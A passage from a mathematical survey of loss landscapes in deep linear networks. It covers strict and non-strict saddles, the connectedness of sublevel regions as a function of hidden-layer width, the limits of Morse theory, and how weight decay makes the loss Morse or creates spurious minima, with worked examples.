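The saddle at loss 2 satisfies the rank condition, since all its matrices have rank 1, but it is still strict because the network has learned the weaker direction instead of the stronger one. Wendin and Altafini's recipe gives a direction with a 2 in the lower left entry of V_1, a 1 in the upper right entry of V_3, and zeros elsewhere. The first part of the form is 5 and the second is −8, so the curvature is −3, which is 1 − 4. Both nonzero entries are off the diagonal. Wendin and Altafini point out that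 gradient flow keeps diagonal weights diagonal, and among diagonal weights this saddle has no direction of negative curvature.

The three ranks must equal the rank of Z as well as one another. With E_ij as before, let W_1 = E_22, W_2 = E_11 and W_3 = E_12. This is a critical point where every layer has rank 1 but the product is zero. It is a strict saddle, since the curvature is −4 in the direction V_1 = V_3 = E_11, V_2 = 0.

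In networks of any depth, a critical point is tightened if at least three weight matrices have rank r. This condition isn't necessary when there are more than three layers. For example, suppose a network has four layers of width two, with W_1 = W_4 = 0 and W_2 = W_3 = E_12. Here r = 0, and only two matrices have rank 0. But W_3W_2 is also zero, so every term of R_2 vanishes and the point is tightened.

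Non-strict saddles can occur at only d loss levels, one for each r from 0 to d − 1, where Z is the best end-to-end matrix of rank at most r. In the example, the levels are 2.5 and 0.5. Achour and colleagues prove that with three or more layers, each of the d levels has both strict and non-strict saddles, and they expect the non-strict ones to be much rarer. The example fits this expectation at level 0.5, where the strict saddles form three families of dimension 7, depending on which of the three weight matrices is invertible. The non-strict saddles form a family of dimension 6, where the closures of these three families meet.

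### Descending without second derivatives

Wendin and Altafini look for ways down that don't depend on the Hessian. Take two critical points, and suppose that the second has learned everything that the first has, plus some additional directions. Let Z_1 and Z_2 be their end-to-end matrices, and follow the straight line

Z(α) = (1 − α)Z_1 + αZ_2

from α = 0 to α = 1. Each additional direction with eigenvalue λ contributes ½(1 − α)²λ to the loss, and the other contributions do not change. The loss therefore falls all the way, whether or not the first point is a strict saddle.

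At the non-strict saddle with loss 0.5, the line runs from diag(2, 0) to diag(2, 1), so Z(α) = diag(2, α). One path of weights with these products is

W_1 = diag(2, s),  W_2 = W_3 = diag(1, s),  where s³ = α.

The loss along the path is ½(1 − s³)². It falls at first order in α but only at third order in the distance moved in weight space, so the descent does not appear in the Hessian, even though the straight line in the space of end-to-end matrices is easy to find.

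Wendin and Altafini assume that a continuous path of weights above the line starts at the given critical point. We can write down such a path in this example, but the earlier two-layer network with target E_12 had none.

For a critical point where the network has learned k of the d_p output directions, they count 2^(d_p − k) − 1 descending paths of this kind, one for each nonempty set of additional directions, and 2ᵏ − 1 ascending ones. In the example, the origin has three descending paths, to diag(2, 0), diag(0, 1) and diag(2, 1). They remark that the loss behaves somewhat like a Morse function along such paths.

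But the number of paths can't replace the index. It is the same for every set of k directions, so it doesn't distinguish a network that has learned the stronger direction from one that has learned the weaker one. The count also leaves out moves that exchange one direction for another. For instance, on the line from diag(0, 1) to diag(2, 0), the loss falls from 2 to 0.4 at α = 0.8 and then rises to 0.5. The rotation used in the proof for any depth connects the same two matrices, and the loss falls all the way along it.

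### What a nondegenerate Hessian would have given

A nondegenerate Hessian at a saddle must have a negative eigenvalue, since otherwise all its eigenvalues would be positive and the point would be a minimum. The Morse–Bott condition also guarantees a negative eigenvalue at a saddle. Under this condition, the only flat directions are those along a family of critical points, so without a negative eigenvalue the curvature across the family would be positive and the loss could not decrease nearby. A non-strict saddle therefore violates the Morse–Bott condition. Under the data conditions above, the origin is a non-strict saddle in every network with three or more layers, so the loss of such a network is never Morse–Bott.

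The index therefore no longer describes how the sublevel region changes. In the table, the non-strict saddle at loss 0.5 has index 0, like the global minimum. Under the rule for Morse functions, a new component would appear at this saddle, but there are already points with lower loss arbitrarily close to it. Determining how the region changes there requires studying the higher-order terms.

Near the saddle, the loss gets flatter as depth increases. If p layers each have a leftover entry s, the loss in the missing direction is ½(1 − sᵖ)², which is about sᵖ below its value at the saddle. For s = 0.1, the loss falls by about 0.01 with two layers, 0.001 with three and 0.00001 with five. In an experiment with five-layer networks, Achour and colleagues found that the optimizer Adam escaped strict saddles quickly but usually needed many more epochs to escape non-strict ones.

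In the two-layer case, an algorithm that stops when the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue has found a global minimum. In the three-layer example, the saddles at 0.5 and 2.5 also pass this test.

Finally, even the slightest weight decay turns the all-zero saddle of a deep network into a local minimum, because the Hessian there is zero. A nondegenerate saddle would remain a saddle under a small enough perturbation.

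## Wide hidden layers: how the regions below a loss level fit together

At a non-strict saddle, the Hessian does not determine how the sublevel region changes, but we can study the region directly by asking which weight settings a path can connect without the loss exceeding a given level. Freeman and Bruna (2016) did this in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* and found that the answer depends on the widths of the hidden layers.

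### What connectedness rules out

They start by showing that the loss has no isolated spurious minima if every component of every sublevel region contains a global minimum, as happens when all the regions are connected. Suppose there were an isolated spurious minimum at level c. Every other point nearby would be higher, so this point would be a component of the sublevel region at level c by itself. That component would contain no global minimum, which contradicts the assumption.

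Freeman and Bruna state the conclusion for all local minima, but their proof works only for isolated ones. A function with a plateau, like the level shelf described earlier, shows the difference:

f(x) = |x| for |x| ≤ 1,  f(x) = 1 for 1 ≤ |x| ≤ 2,  f(x) = |x| − 1 for |x| ≥ 2.

Every nonempty sublevel region of f is an interval around 0, so it is connected and contains the global minimum. Yet every x with 1 < x ≤ 2 is a spurious local minimum.

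The point x = 1, at the edge of the plateau, is not a local minimum. If a point is a local minimum with value c, then all nearby points in the sublevel region at level c also have value c and are local minima too. The spurious minima with value c in a component therefore either fill it or have an edge point that is not a local minimum. If every component contains a global minimum, they cannot fill one, so such an edge point must exist. The condition thus excludes plateaus that are closed off on all sides but allows plateaus with an exit. Conversely, if a polynomial loss attains its lowest value on every component and no component consists entirely of spurious minima, then every component contains a global minimum.

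Plateaus with an exit also occur in real networks. In the autoencoder with tied weights (a, b) and a single data point, the spurious minima (0, b) with b² > 2 all lie at level 1. The sublevel region is connected from level 1 upward. Below level 1 it has two pieces, one containing the global minimum (1, 0) and the other (−1, 0). Every component therefore contains a global minimum, and the exits from the plateaus are at b = √2 and b = −√2. A descent method that arrives in the middle of a plateau has no local information about where the exit is.

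Freeman and Bruna discuss this degenerate case and, like Venturi and colleagues, propose to exclude it with strictly descending paths.

*On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019) pairs connectedness with the property that every component of every level set (the points where the loss equals c) is unbounded. This rules out bounded valleys, with or without a global minimum. Deep linear networks with at least two layers have this property at any width, because rescaling two neighbouring layers can send the weights to infinity without changing the loss. The property does not help decide whether a region is connected, because it holds even for the two-weight network, whose low sublevel regions have two pieces.

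### Shrinking all the weights

The scaling argument for the two-weight network works at any depth, for any widths and any convex F. Let c be at least F(0), the loss when all weights are zero. Take weights with loss at most c and multiply them all by a number t between 0 and 1. Then

G(tW_1,...,tW_p) = F(tᵖZ)
 ≤ (1 − tᵖ)F(0) + tᵖF(Z)
 ≤ c.

The middle step uses the convexity of F. As t goes from 1 to 0, the whole region shrinks to the origin, and no point leaves the region along the way. The region is therefore contractible, so it is connected and has no holes of any dimension.

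With squared loss, no critical value is above F(0) = ½‖Y‖². Any change in the topology of the region below a loss level therefore happens between the global minimum and F(0). The shrinking argument does not apply in that range, because the region below such a level does not contain the origin.

### One more hidden unit

Below level ½, the sublevel region of the two-weight network has two separate pieces. Give the network a second hidden unit, and the loss becomes

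½(1 − v_1w_1 − v_2w_2)².

The weights v = w = (1, 0) and v = w = (−1, 0) are both global minima. The curve v = w = (cos t, sin t) joins them as t goes from 0 to π, and the loss is zero along the whole path.

The index of the saddle at the origin grows with width and equals h, the number of hidden units. If p = (v + w)/2 and q = (v − w)/2, the network's output is ‖p‖² − ‖q‖², and near the origin the loss is approximately ½ − ‖p‖² + ‖q‖², which decreases along the h directions of p. The global minima satisfy ‖p‖² = 1 + ‖q‖², and shrinking q to zero turns this set into the unit sphere in h dimensions.

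For h = 1 that sphere is a pair of points, and a 1-handle joins them. For h = 2 it is a circle, and a 2-handle fills it in. For h = 3 it is an ordinary sphere, and a 3-handle fills the inside. The result above level ½ is contractible in every case, as the shrinking argument requires, but the handle joins separate pieces only when the network has one hidden unit.

### Freeman and Bruna's theorem

Freeman and Bruna prove that each sublevel region of the squared loss is connected if every hidden layer is strictly wider than the smaller of the input and the output. The theorem holds for any depth, requires no rank condition on the data, and applies to the expected loss over a distribution of examples.

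The proof is by induction on the number of layers. With a single layer the loss is convex, so a straight line joins any two points of a sublevel region. For a deeper network, suppose the output has m entries and is no larger than the input (otherwise we transpose everything). We treat the product of the last two matrices, W_pW_{p−1}, as one layer. By induction, a path joins the two given settings of this shorter network without rising above level c.

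We then have to split the merged layer back into W_p and W_{p−1} at every point along the path. W_p is an m × n matrix, where n is the width of the last hidden layer. If its rows stay linearly independent, we can always solve for W_{p−1} and choose the solution continuously. So we need to move W_p from its initial value to its final one through matrices with independent rows. If n = m, the determinant of W_p cannot change sign on the way, so the move is impossible when the initial and final determinants have opposite signs. If n > m, there is at least one spare dimension, so we can move any m independent vectors continuously to any other m independent vectors without their becoming dependent.

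If the rows of W_p are dependent at one of the ends, we can first make them independent without changing the loss. We shrink to zero the part of W_{p−1}'s output that W_p maps to zero. We can then change W_p freely on those hidden directions until its rows are independent.

One line of Freeman and Bruna's appendix has "at least as wide" instead of "strictly wider". The two-weight network is a counterexample to the theorem in that form, but the proof uses the strict inequality where it is needed. They also state that a strictly decreasing path leads from every point to the lowest level, though their construction only keeps the loss below its starting value. For full-rank data, such a path follows from the gradient-flow argument used earlier for networks of any depth.

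### How many pieces there are

Trager and colleagues' count of factorizations shows that the width condition cannot be weakened when Z⋆ has full rank. If r is the largest rank the widths allow and b is the number of hidden layers of width exactly r, then the set of factorizations of a rank-r matrix has 2ᵇ connected components. Under Freeman and Bruna's condition, r is the smaller of the input and output sizes and every hidden layer is wider, so b = 0 and every end-to-end matrix has a connected set of factorizations.

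This gives a shorter proof of their theorem. If two weight settings have loss at most c, then by convexity the loss is also at most c along the straight line between their end-to-end matrices. We can follow this line in weight space by fixing suitable full-rank matrices in all layers but one and varying the other. At each end of the line, the resulting weights have the same product as the original weights, so a path of constant loss joins the two.

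If b is positive and the network has no bottleneck, the same reasoning gives the number of pieces at every level. Suppose that Z⋆ has full rank. The sublevel region has exactly 2ᵇ pieces as long as the level is below the loss of every matrix of lower rank. The pieces all join at the loss of the best matrix of rank r − 1, because a matrix of lower rank has a connected set of factorizations. By the Eckart–Young theorem, this loss exceeds the minimum by half the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ.

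When X is the identity and Y = diag(2, 1), the critical values are 0, 0.5, 2 and 2.5, and the pieces are as follows.

| Hidden widths | Pieces just above the lowest loss | Level at which they join |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | already connected |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2, 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

The last row is a bottleneck with a lowest loss of 0.5. Its best weights form two pieces, which differ in the sign of the hidden unit. A path between them that keeps its highest loss as low as possible turns W_2 through 180 degrees and passes the saddle diag(0, 1) halfway. A bottleneck always has a hidden layer of width exactly r, so its best weights form several pieces whenever Z⋆ has rank at least r.

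Every piece in the table contains a global minimum. Freeman and Bruna acknowledge that connectedness is sufficient but not necessary, since symmetric copies of a minimum can lie at the same level. They call this case brittle because one has to check that all the copies have the same loss, and the number of copies can grow exponentially. In a linear network the check is easy, since all the copies compute the same matrix.

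Known width conditions for networks with activation functions depend on the amount of data instead. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2021), for example, requires the first hidden layer to have one more unit than there are training examples.

### Building the region one critical value at a time

To explain these counts with Morse theory, we would raise the loss level from the minimum and record how the region below it changes at each critical value. For a Morse–Bott loss, the change at each critical value is to attach a bundle of discs over the critical family.

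Here are the stages for a two-layer network with the same Y. The indices come from the formula of Kunin and colleagues, and the derivation of that formula extends to wide hidden layers.

| Level | Directions learned | Index, 2 hidden units | Index, 3 hidden units | With 3 hidden units, the family shrinks to | Euler characteristic contribution, 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | both | 0 | 0 | the rotations of three-dimensional space | 0 |
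| 0.5 | the stronger | 1 | 2 | a sphere | 2 |
| 2 | the weaker | 2 | 3 | a sphere | −2 |
| 2.5 | none | 4 | 6 | a point | 1 |

With two hidden units, the family at level 0.5 shrinks to a circle and has index 1. Attaching a line segment at every point of the circle gives a ring-shaped strip. The strip has one edge on each of the two pieces of the region below, so it joins them. With three hidden units, no saddle has index 1, so no stage can join pieces. Since the region is connected at the end, it must be connected from the start. The contributions in this case add up to 0 + 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, as they should because the final region is contractible.

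The same reasoning applies to every two-layer network with m inputs, m outputs and k > m hidden units, if Z⋆ has distinct positive singular values. At a saddle of rank ℓ, the index is at least (k − ℓ)(m − ℓ). The first factor is at least 2 and the second is at least 1, so no saddle has index 1. If the decomposition were valid, this would prove Freeman and Bruna's theorem for these networks using Morse theory.

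### Where the decomposition breaks

The families of critical points are unbounded, and so are the sublevel regions. In the two-weight network this did no harm, because the gradient grows with the weights. Larger networks are less cooperative. With two layers, two hidden units and the same Y, consider

W_1 = [t, t; 0, 1/t],  W_2 = diag(1/t, t),

where the semicolon separates the rows. The product is [1, 1; 0, 1] for every t, so the loss is always 1, which is not a critical value. But the length of the gradient is √3/t, which tends to zero as t grows. The downhill deformation that should preserve the region's shape between critical values could therefore carry points off to infinity.

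Gradient flow avoids this problem when the data has full rank and the hidden layers are at least as wide as the output. Wendin and Altafini prove that its trajectories converge, so a trajectory that starts in a band of loss values with no critical values must leave through the bottom of the band in finite time. Following the trajectories deforms the region below the band's top onto the region below its bottom, even though the times they take have no common upper bound.

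There is no such easy fix at the critical values. The saddles at level 0.5 include W_1 = diag(2/s, 0), W_2 = diag(s, 0) for every s > 0, and for large s the smallest positive eigenvalue of the Hessian is about 3/s², which tends to zero as s grows. The usual proof of the attachment step assumes a compact family of saddles, on which the positive eigenvalues have a positive lower bound.

A worse problem arises with three or more layers, because the critical families are no longer manifolds. A point is critical if the leftover blocks of two layers are zero, and each choice of two layers gives its own piece of the family. With three layers, the three pieces cross where all three blocks are zero, just as the coordinate axes cross in the three-weight network. The discs in a bundle must have the same dimension all along the family, but the negative eigenvalues that determine this dimension disappear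 at the crossing. Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks*, encounter a similar obstacle in networks with activation functions, where branches of global minima with different dimensions cross.

The decomposition can fail even for two layers if the target has low rank. For Y = 0, the global minima are all the weights whose product is zero. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi classify such weights up to a change of basis in every layer, including the input and output, and find finitely many classes. For two 2 × 2 layers there are six, one for each possible pair of ranks. They form three pieces: W_1 = 0, W_2 = 0, and the pairs with W_2W_1 = 0 in which both matrices have rank at most 1. The first two have dimension 4 and the third has dimension 5. All three meet at the origin, so the minima do not form the smooth manifold that the first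 stage of the decomposition should start from.

If the minima of a Morse–Bott function form a manifold of codimension C (the number of dimensions by which it falls short of the whole space), the volume of the region where the function is within c of its minimum shrinks like c to the power C/2, measured in a bounded part of the space. For other functions the exponent can be smaller. For example, the interval where x⁴ ≤ c has length 2c^(1/4), so the exponent is 1/4 rather than 1/2, although C is 1. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi show that deep linear networks always have the exponent C/2, as Morse–Bott functions do, up to logarithmic factors in the volume, and so they call these networks "mildly singular". In the example with Y = 0, the codimension is 8 − 5 = 3, so the exponent is 3/2.

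### Arcs between critical families

Explicit paths replace the decomposition. Freeman and Bruna connect points by paths along which the loss never rises above a given level. Lejay and colleagues descend from one critical end-to-end matrix to another by rotating a learned direction or adding a new one. Wendin and Altafini draw straight lines between critical end-to-end matrices, and the loss along each line depends on which singular directions the network has learned at each end. They call a path of weights an arc if its end-to-end matrix follows such a line. The loss is constant along an arc if the network has learned the same directions at both ends. If it has learned all of those directions and more at one end, the loss falls steadily towards that end. If it has learned some direction at each end that it has not learned at the other, the loss may rise and fall along the way.

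Their main numerical example has five layers and four outputs, so there are 16 sets of learned directions and 120 pairs of different sets. In 65 pairs one set contains the other, and the arc descends. The other 55 pairs are mixed. The loss depends only on the end-to-end matrix, so it changes the same way along every arc above the same line, contrary to their remark that it may fall steadily along some of these arcs and not others.

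A trajectory of gradient flow can connect two critical points, though it takes infinitely long to leave one and to reach the other. In the two-weight network, for example, gradient flow on the diagonal v = w runs from the origin to (1, 1), both critical points, and traces the same curve as the arc between them. Wendin and Altafini's argument that an arc cannot be a trajectory because it connects two critical points is therefore unsound.

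There are better reasons why most arcs are not trajectories. Gradient flow never raises the loss, which excludes many of the mixed arcs. It also learns strong directions faster than weak ones, whereas a straight line adds them in fixed proportion. Consider the arc from the origin to diag(2, 1) in the two-layer example. Gradient flow keeps W_1W_1ᵀ − W_2ᵀW_2 constant, and for a trajectory that leaves the origin this difference is zero. At the point Z = α diag(2, 1), the end-to-end matrix then changes at the rate

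2α(1 − α) diag(4, 1).

The first entry grows four times as fast as the second, but to stay on the line it would have to grow twice as fast. So no trajectory from the origin can follow this line, whichever weights we choose above it.

The arcs also do not determine how many pieces a sublevel region has, because one line of end-to-end matrices can have arcs that end in different places. With two hidden units, start at the saddle diag(2, 0) and take

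W_1 = diag(2, s),  W_2 = diag(1, s).

The product is diag(2, s²), so it follows the same line to the global minimum whether s moves from 0 to 1 or from 0 to −1. But the determinant of W_2 is positive at the end of one arc and negative at the end of the other, so the arcs end in separate pieces of the set of minima. A third hidden unit connects these pieces, because the second direction can shift gradually to the new unit and then back to the original one with the opposite sign, while the loss stays at zero.

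## Weight decay: a penalty can make the loss Morse and can also create spurious minima

Weight decay adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss, so training minimizes

G(W_1,...,W_p) + (λ/2)(‖W_1‖² + ... + ‖W_p‖²)

for some λ > 0. The penalty keeps the sublevel regions bounded, which removes one of the two obstacles to Morse theory. The other obstacle, degenerate critical points, goes away under some penalties but not under others. With three or more layers, weight decay also creates spurious minima that the original loss does not have.

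### A separate coefficient for each weight

Mehta, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss Surface Of Deep Linear Networks Viewed Through The Algebraic Geometry Lens*, gave each weight w_i its own positive coefficient c_i, so that the penalty is half the sum of all c_iw_i². They proved that if the coefficients are drawn at random, then with probability one every critical point with no zero weight is isolated and nondegenerate.

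The proof comes down to counting equations. At a critical point of the penalized loss, ∂G/∂w_i + c_iw_i = 0. If no weight is zero, the weights therefore determine the coefficients:

c_i = −(∂G/∂w_i)/w_i.

This formula defines a map from weights to coefficients, and the critical points for a given choice of coefficients are the weights that map to it. The map's Jacobian is the Hessian of the penalized loss with row i divided by −w_i, so it is invertible exactly when the critical point is nondegenerate. By Sard's theorem, the map sends the points where its Jacobian is not invertible to a set of volume zero, so almost no choice of coefficients has a degenerate critical point of this kind.

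Critical points with zero weights need a separate argument because the formula divides by w_i. Mehta and colleagues also treated critical points with a prescribed pattern of zeros, but their proof holds the zero weights fixed, so it shows nondegeneracy only with respect to the other weights. Bottman and colleagues proved the full result using a theorem from Lerario's *Plenty of Morse functions by perturbing with sums of squares* (2011). The theorem states that adding a sum of squares with generic coefficients turns any smooth function into a Morse function.

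Zero weights do not prevent the loss from being Morse. The penalty coefficient of a zero weight does not affect the gradient at the critical point, so we can vary it without moving that point. The Hessian block for the nonzero weights is already invertible, so only exceptional values of the zero weights' coefficients make the full Hessian singular.

None of this depends on the network being linear. The theorem of Bottman and colleagues covers any architecture with a smooth activation function, such as tanh, and any smooth loss. It doesn't cover ReLU, a common activation function, because ReLU has a kink at zero.

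Mehta and colleagues also computed the critical points of small networks. The gradient equations are polynomial, so numerical homotopy continuation can find all their isolated complex solutions by tracking solutions from an easier system. The real solutions are the critical points. A network with two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and at least two training examples had 225 complex solutions, of which at most 29 were real in 1,000 random samples. The largest numbers of real solutions across all their configurations were 9, 29, 65 and 73. All are odd, as the Euler characteristic count requires for a Morse function with bounded sublevel regions.

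### One coefficient for all weights

In practice all weights usually share one coefficient. Bottman and colleagues proved that the loss of a wide linear network is then not Morse. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The network is fully connected and uses the squared loss.
- Every hidden layer has at least two units and is at least as wide as the input and output layers.
- No constant function is among the best linear fits to the data. (Their networks may add a constant vector, called a bias, at each layer.)

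For every sufficiently small λ > 0, the global minima of the penalized loss then form continuous families.

The proof uses a change of basis in a hidden layer by an invertible matrix P, which leaves the end-to-end matrix unchanged. If P is a rotation, it also preserves the lengths of the columns of W_k and the rows of W_{k+1}, so the penalty is unchanged too. A global minimum exists because the penalized loss grows without bound as the weights grow. For small λ, the network computes a non-constant function at this minimum, because fitting the data well adds little penalty, so W_k is not zero. Rotating the hidden units through a varying angle then gives a curve of global minima.

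This argument requires only one hidden layer with at least two units. A layer with a single unit can be sign-flipped but not rotated, so the theorem does not apply to networks with one unit per layer.

The smallest example has one input, two hidden units and one output:

½(1 − v_1w_1 − v_2w_2)² + (λ/2)(v_1² + v_2² + w_1² + w_2²).

For λ < 1, the global minima are the points with v = w and v_1² + v_2² = 1 − λ, which form a circle. If the two weights of the first unit instead have decay coefficient c_1 and those of the second have c_2, with c_1 < c_2 < 1, the circle is replaced by two minima that use only the first unit and two saddles of index 1 that use only the second. The origin has index 2, so the alternating sum of the numbers of critical points of each index is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. This loss is Morse and has no spurious minimum.

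Bottman and colleagues also state a more general principle, which is too strong. They say that adding weight decay never makes a function Morse if a rotation leaves the function unchanged and moves one of its critical points. The zero function on the plane satisfies this condition, yet adding (λ/2)(x² + y²) makes it Morse. The rotation has to move a critical point of the penalized function, as it does in their theorem on linear networks.

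Akhtiamov and Thomson hoped, from a loose argument, that ordinary weight decay would give a Morse function. The theorem also shows that no small λ does this for these networks. A large enough λ does, but only because the all-zero network is then the only critical point. Bottman and colleagues conjecture that ordinary weight decay makes the loss Morse for networks with smooth nonlinear activations and enough data.

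They also examined a penalty proportional to the product ‖W_1‖²···‖W_p‖². Rescaling two neighbouring layers by reciprocal factors leaves this penalty unchanged, so sublevel sets stay unbounded. With three or more layers, the Hessian at the origin stays zero, so the loss is not even Morse–Bott.

### The autoencoder with weight decay

Continuous families of minima are less of a problem if the loss is Morse–Bott and the families are bounded. Kunin and colleagues showed that both conditions hold for the two-layer linear autoencoder. Their work began with a surprising result in an earlier paper, which had reported that a trained autoencoder reveals the individual principal directions, even though the unpenalized loss cannot determine them. They found that the paper's code used weight decay.

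The penalty reduces the symmetries of the loss from all invertible changes of basis in the hidden layer to rotations and reflections. Kunin and colleagues also proved that at every critical point the encoder and decoder are transposes of each other, W_1 = W_2ᵀ.

To see this, let C = (I − Z)XXᵀ. The gradient equations are

W_2ᵀC = λW_1 and CW_1ᵀ = λW_2.

Multiplying the second equation on the right by W_2ᵀ gives CZᵀ = λW_2W_2ᵀ. It follows that XXᵀZᵀ is symmetric, and so is C. Writing C as C(I − Zᵀ) + CZᵀ gives

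C = (I − Z)XXᵀ(I − Z)ᵀ + λW_2W_2ᵀ,

so C has no negative eigenvalue. Now transpose the second gradient equation to W_1C = λW_2ᵀ and subtract it from the first. The result is (W_1 − W_2ᵀ)(C + λI) = 0. Since C + λI is invertible, W_1 = W_2ᵀ.

The critical points again correspond to sets of principal directions, but the penalty makes the network scale each learned direction by 1 − λ/μ instead of 1, where μ is the direction's eigenvalue in XXᵀ. The network can't learn directions with μ ≤ λ. Because the factors differ from one direction to the next, the singular vectors of W_2 are the principal directions themselves.

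If the eigenvalues are distinct and none equals λ, the penalized loss is Morse–Bott. In a network with k hidden units, each family of critical points of rank ℓ is bounded and has dimension kℓ − ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2. Kunin and colleagues give the same index formula as without the penalty, but it needs correcting when λ exceeds some of the eigenvalues. An unused hidden unit can lower the loss by moving towards an omitted eigenvector only if that eigenvector's eigenvalue is above λ, so m in the term (k − ℓ)(m − ℓ) should count only the eigenvalues above λ. In their one-unit example, the origin is a global minimum with index 0 when λ is large, but the formula gives 1.

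Because the regions and families are bounded, we can build the sublevel region one critical value at a time without the difficulties of the unpenalized loss. As an example, we use X equal to the identity, Y = diag(2, 1), two hidden units and λ = 0.1.

| Directions learned | Penalized loss | Index | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.29 | 0 | two circles |
| the stronger | 0.695 | 1 | a circle |
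| the weaker | 2.095 | 2 | a circle |
| none | 2.5 | 4 | a point |

As without the penalty, a strip joins the two pieces at the second level, and only the origin contributes to the Euler characteristic, which is 1.

### Three weights and nine critical points

Depth changes the picture, and one unit per layer is enough to see how. Add weight decay to the three-weight loss:

½(1 − uvw)² + (λ/2)(u² + v² + w²).

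Set the partial derivatives to zero and multiply each by its own weight. This gives

uvw(1 − uvw) = λu² = λv² = λw².

All three weights therefore have the same absolute value s. If s is not zero, the product uvw must lie between 0 and 1, so it equals s³ and

s(1 − s³) = λ.

For λ = 0.1 the solutions are s ≈ 0.100 and s ≈ 0.964. As without the penalty, four sign patterns make the product positive, so each solution gives four critical points. The Hessian at these points has eigenvalues 2λ, 2λ and s(4s³ − 1).

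| Critical points | Number | Loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the origin | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | spurious minimum |
| absolute values ≈ 0.100 | 4 | 0.5005 | 0.2, 0.2, −0.0997 | saddle of index 1 |
| absolute values ≈ 0.964 | 4 | 0.145 | 0.2, 0.2, 2.49 | global minimum |

All nine critical points are nondegenerate, so the loss is Morse, and its sublevel regions are bounded. The count is 5 − 4 = 1, as Morse theory requires.

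In the original loss, the degenerate critical set consisted of three axes of saddles that met at the origin. The penalty pulls points on these axes towards zero, so only the origin is still critical. Just above level 0.145, the sublevel region has four pieces. A fifth appears around the origin at 0.5, and at 0.5005 each saddle connects it to one of the other four.

The minimum at the origin is very shallow, with a surrounding barrier about λ³/2 high, or 0.0005 in this case. But the loss never increases along gradient flow, so a trajectory that starts on the diagonal u = v = w with a positive value below 0.100 ends at the origin.

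With two weights, by contrast, the origin stays a saddle as long as λ is below 1, because the Hessian of ½(1 − vw)² + (λ/2)(v² + w²) there has eigenvalues λ − 1 and λ + 1. For these λ, the only other critical points are the two global minima v = w = ±√(1 − λ), so the number of minima minus the number of saddles is 2 − 1 = 1.

The unpenalized three-weight loss has a zero Hessian at the origin, so any penalty, however small, makes the origin a minimum. With two weights, the data-fitting term that lowers the loss is −vw, which is quadratic like the penalty, so the origin is a minimum only if the penalty's coefficient is large enough.

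### Spurious minima at any depth

The same reasoning applies to any network with three or more layers, whatever its widths and data. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022) proves that in networks with at least two hidden layers (three or more weight matrices), the all-zero point is a local minimum with a positive definite Hessian. The proof allows random noise in the hidden units, as in the training technique dropout, but only one output. With one hidden layer, zero is a global minimum if the penalty is strong compared with the correlation between inputs and targets, and otherwise it is not a minimum. The threshold λ = 1 for two weights is the simplest case. For deeper networks, the paper gives a condition under which the global minimum is not at zero, which makes the minimum at zero spurious.

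They argue that this minimum can matter in practice because common initialization schemes can place the weights in its basin when inputs and targets are only weakly correlated. In their experiment, tanh and ReLU networks with two hidden layers of width 32 got stuck at zero on such tasks, while linear regression did not. In *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, Boursier and Bowditch (2025) found that for two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay, spurious minima become a negligible fraction of all local minima only at very large widths.

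Zero is not the only place where spurious minima appear. Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, classified all critical points for any widths and any target Y when X is the identity. Their starting point is a balance between the layers. At a critical point, the gradient equation for W_k reads

(W_p···W_{k+1})ᵀ∇F(Z)(W_{k−1}···W_1)ᵀ = −λW_k.

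Multiply it on the right by W_kᵀ, and multiply the equation for W_{k+1} on the left by W_{k+1}ᵀ. The left-hand sides then agree, so

W_kW_kᵀ = W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1}.

All layers therefore have the same nonzero singular values, and the network splits into separate chains with one unit per layer. A chain that learns a direction with singular value y in Y has the same weight s in every layer, where

sᵖ⁻²(y − sᵖ) = λ.

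With three or more layers, this equation has two positive solutions if y is large enough and none if y is too small. At the borderline value of y the two solutions coincide. Chen and colleagues obtain the following classification for p ≥ 3:

- If any chain uses the smaller solution, or the learned directions are not the strongest ones, the point is a strict saddle.
- If the learned directions are the strongest ones and every chain uses the larger solution, the point is a local minimum. It is global if each of the d strongest directions, taken on its own, has the lowest penalized loss it can have, and otherwise it is spurious.
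- If the learned directions are the strongest ones and some chain uses a double solution, the point is a non-strict saddle.

In the second case, the network can stop after learning any number of directions. Take three layers of width two with Y = diag(2, 1) and λ = 0.1. The penalized loss has local minima at three levels: 0.380, where the network has learned both directions; 0.735, where it has learned only the stronger one; and 2.5, where it has learned nothing. The last two are spurious. They replace the non-strict saddles of the unpenalized loss, which lie at 0.5 and 2.5. The unpenalized loss also has strict saddles at those two levels, but they require extra rank in some layers, and the balance condition rules this out because it gives every layer the same rank. A network that has learned only the weaker direction is still at a strict saddle.

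Non-strict saddles now occur only for exceptional penalties. If layer k has its own coefficient λ_k, Chen and colleagues show that every critical point is a local minimum or a strict saddle exactly when none of the d largest singular values y of Y satisfies an equation that simplifies to

λ_1λ_2···λ_p = y²ᵖ⁻² · pᵖ(p − 2)ᵖ⁻² / (2p − 2)²ᵖ⁻².

For three layers with a common λ and y = 1, this is λ³ = 27/256, or λ ≈ 0.472.

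### Two layers are safe only under conditions

For two layers, Chen and colleagues quote an earlier result that, when X is the identity, every critical point is a global minimum or a strict saddle. Their own theorem also assumes that X is the identity. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) describes this case as equivalent to training a deep linear network whenever the input covariance matrix has full rank. That is true of the unpenalized loss, because X can be absorbed into W_1. But this substitution changes the penalty on W_1, and the conclusion about critical points can then fail.

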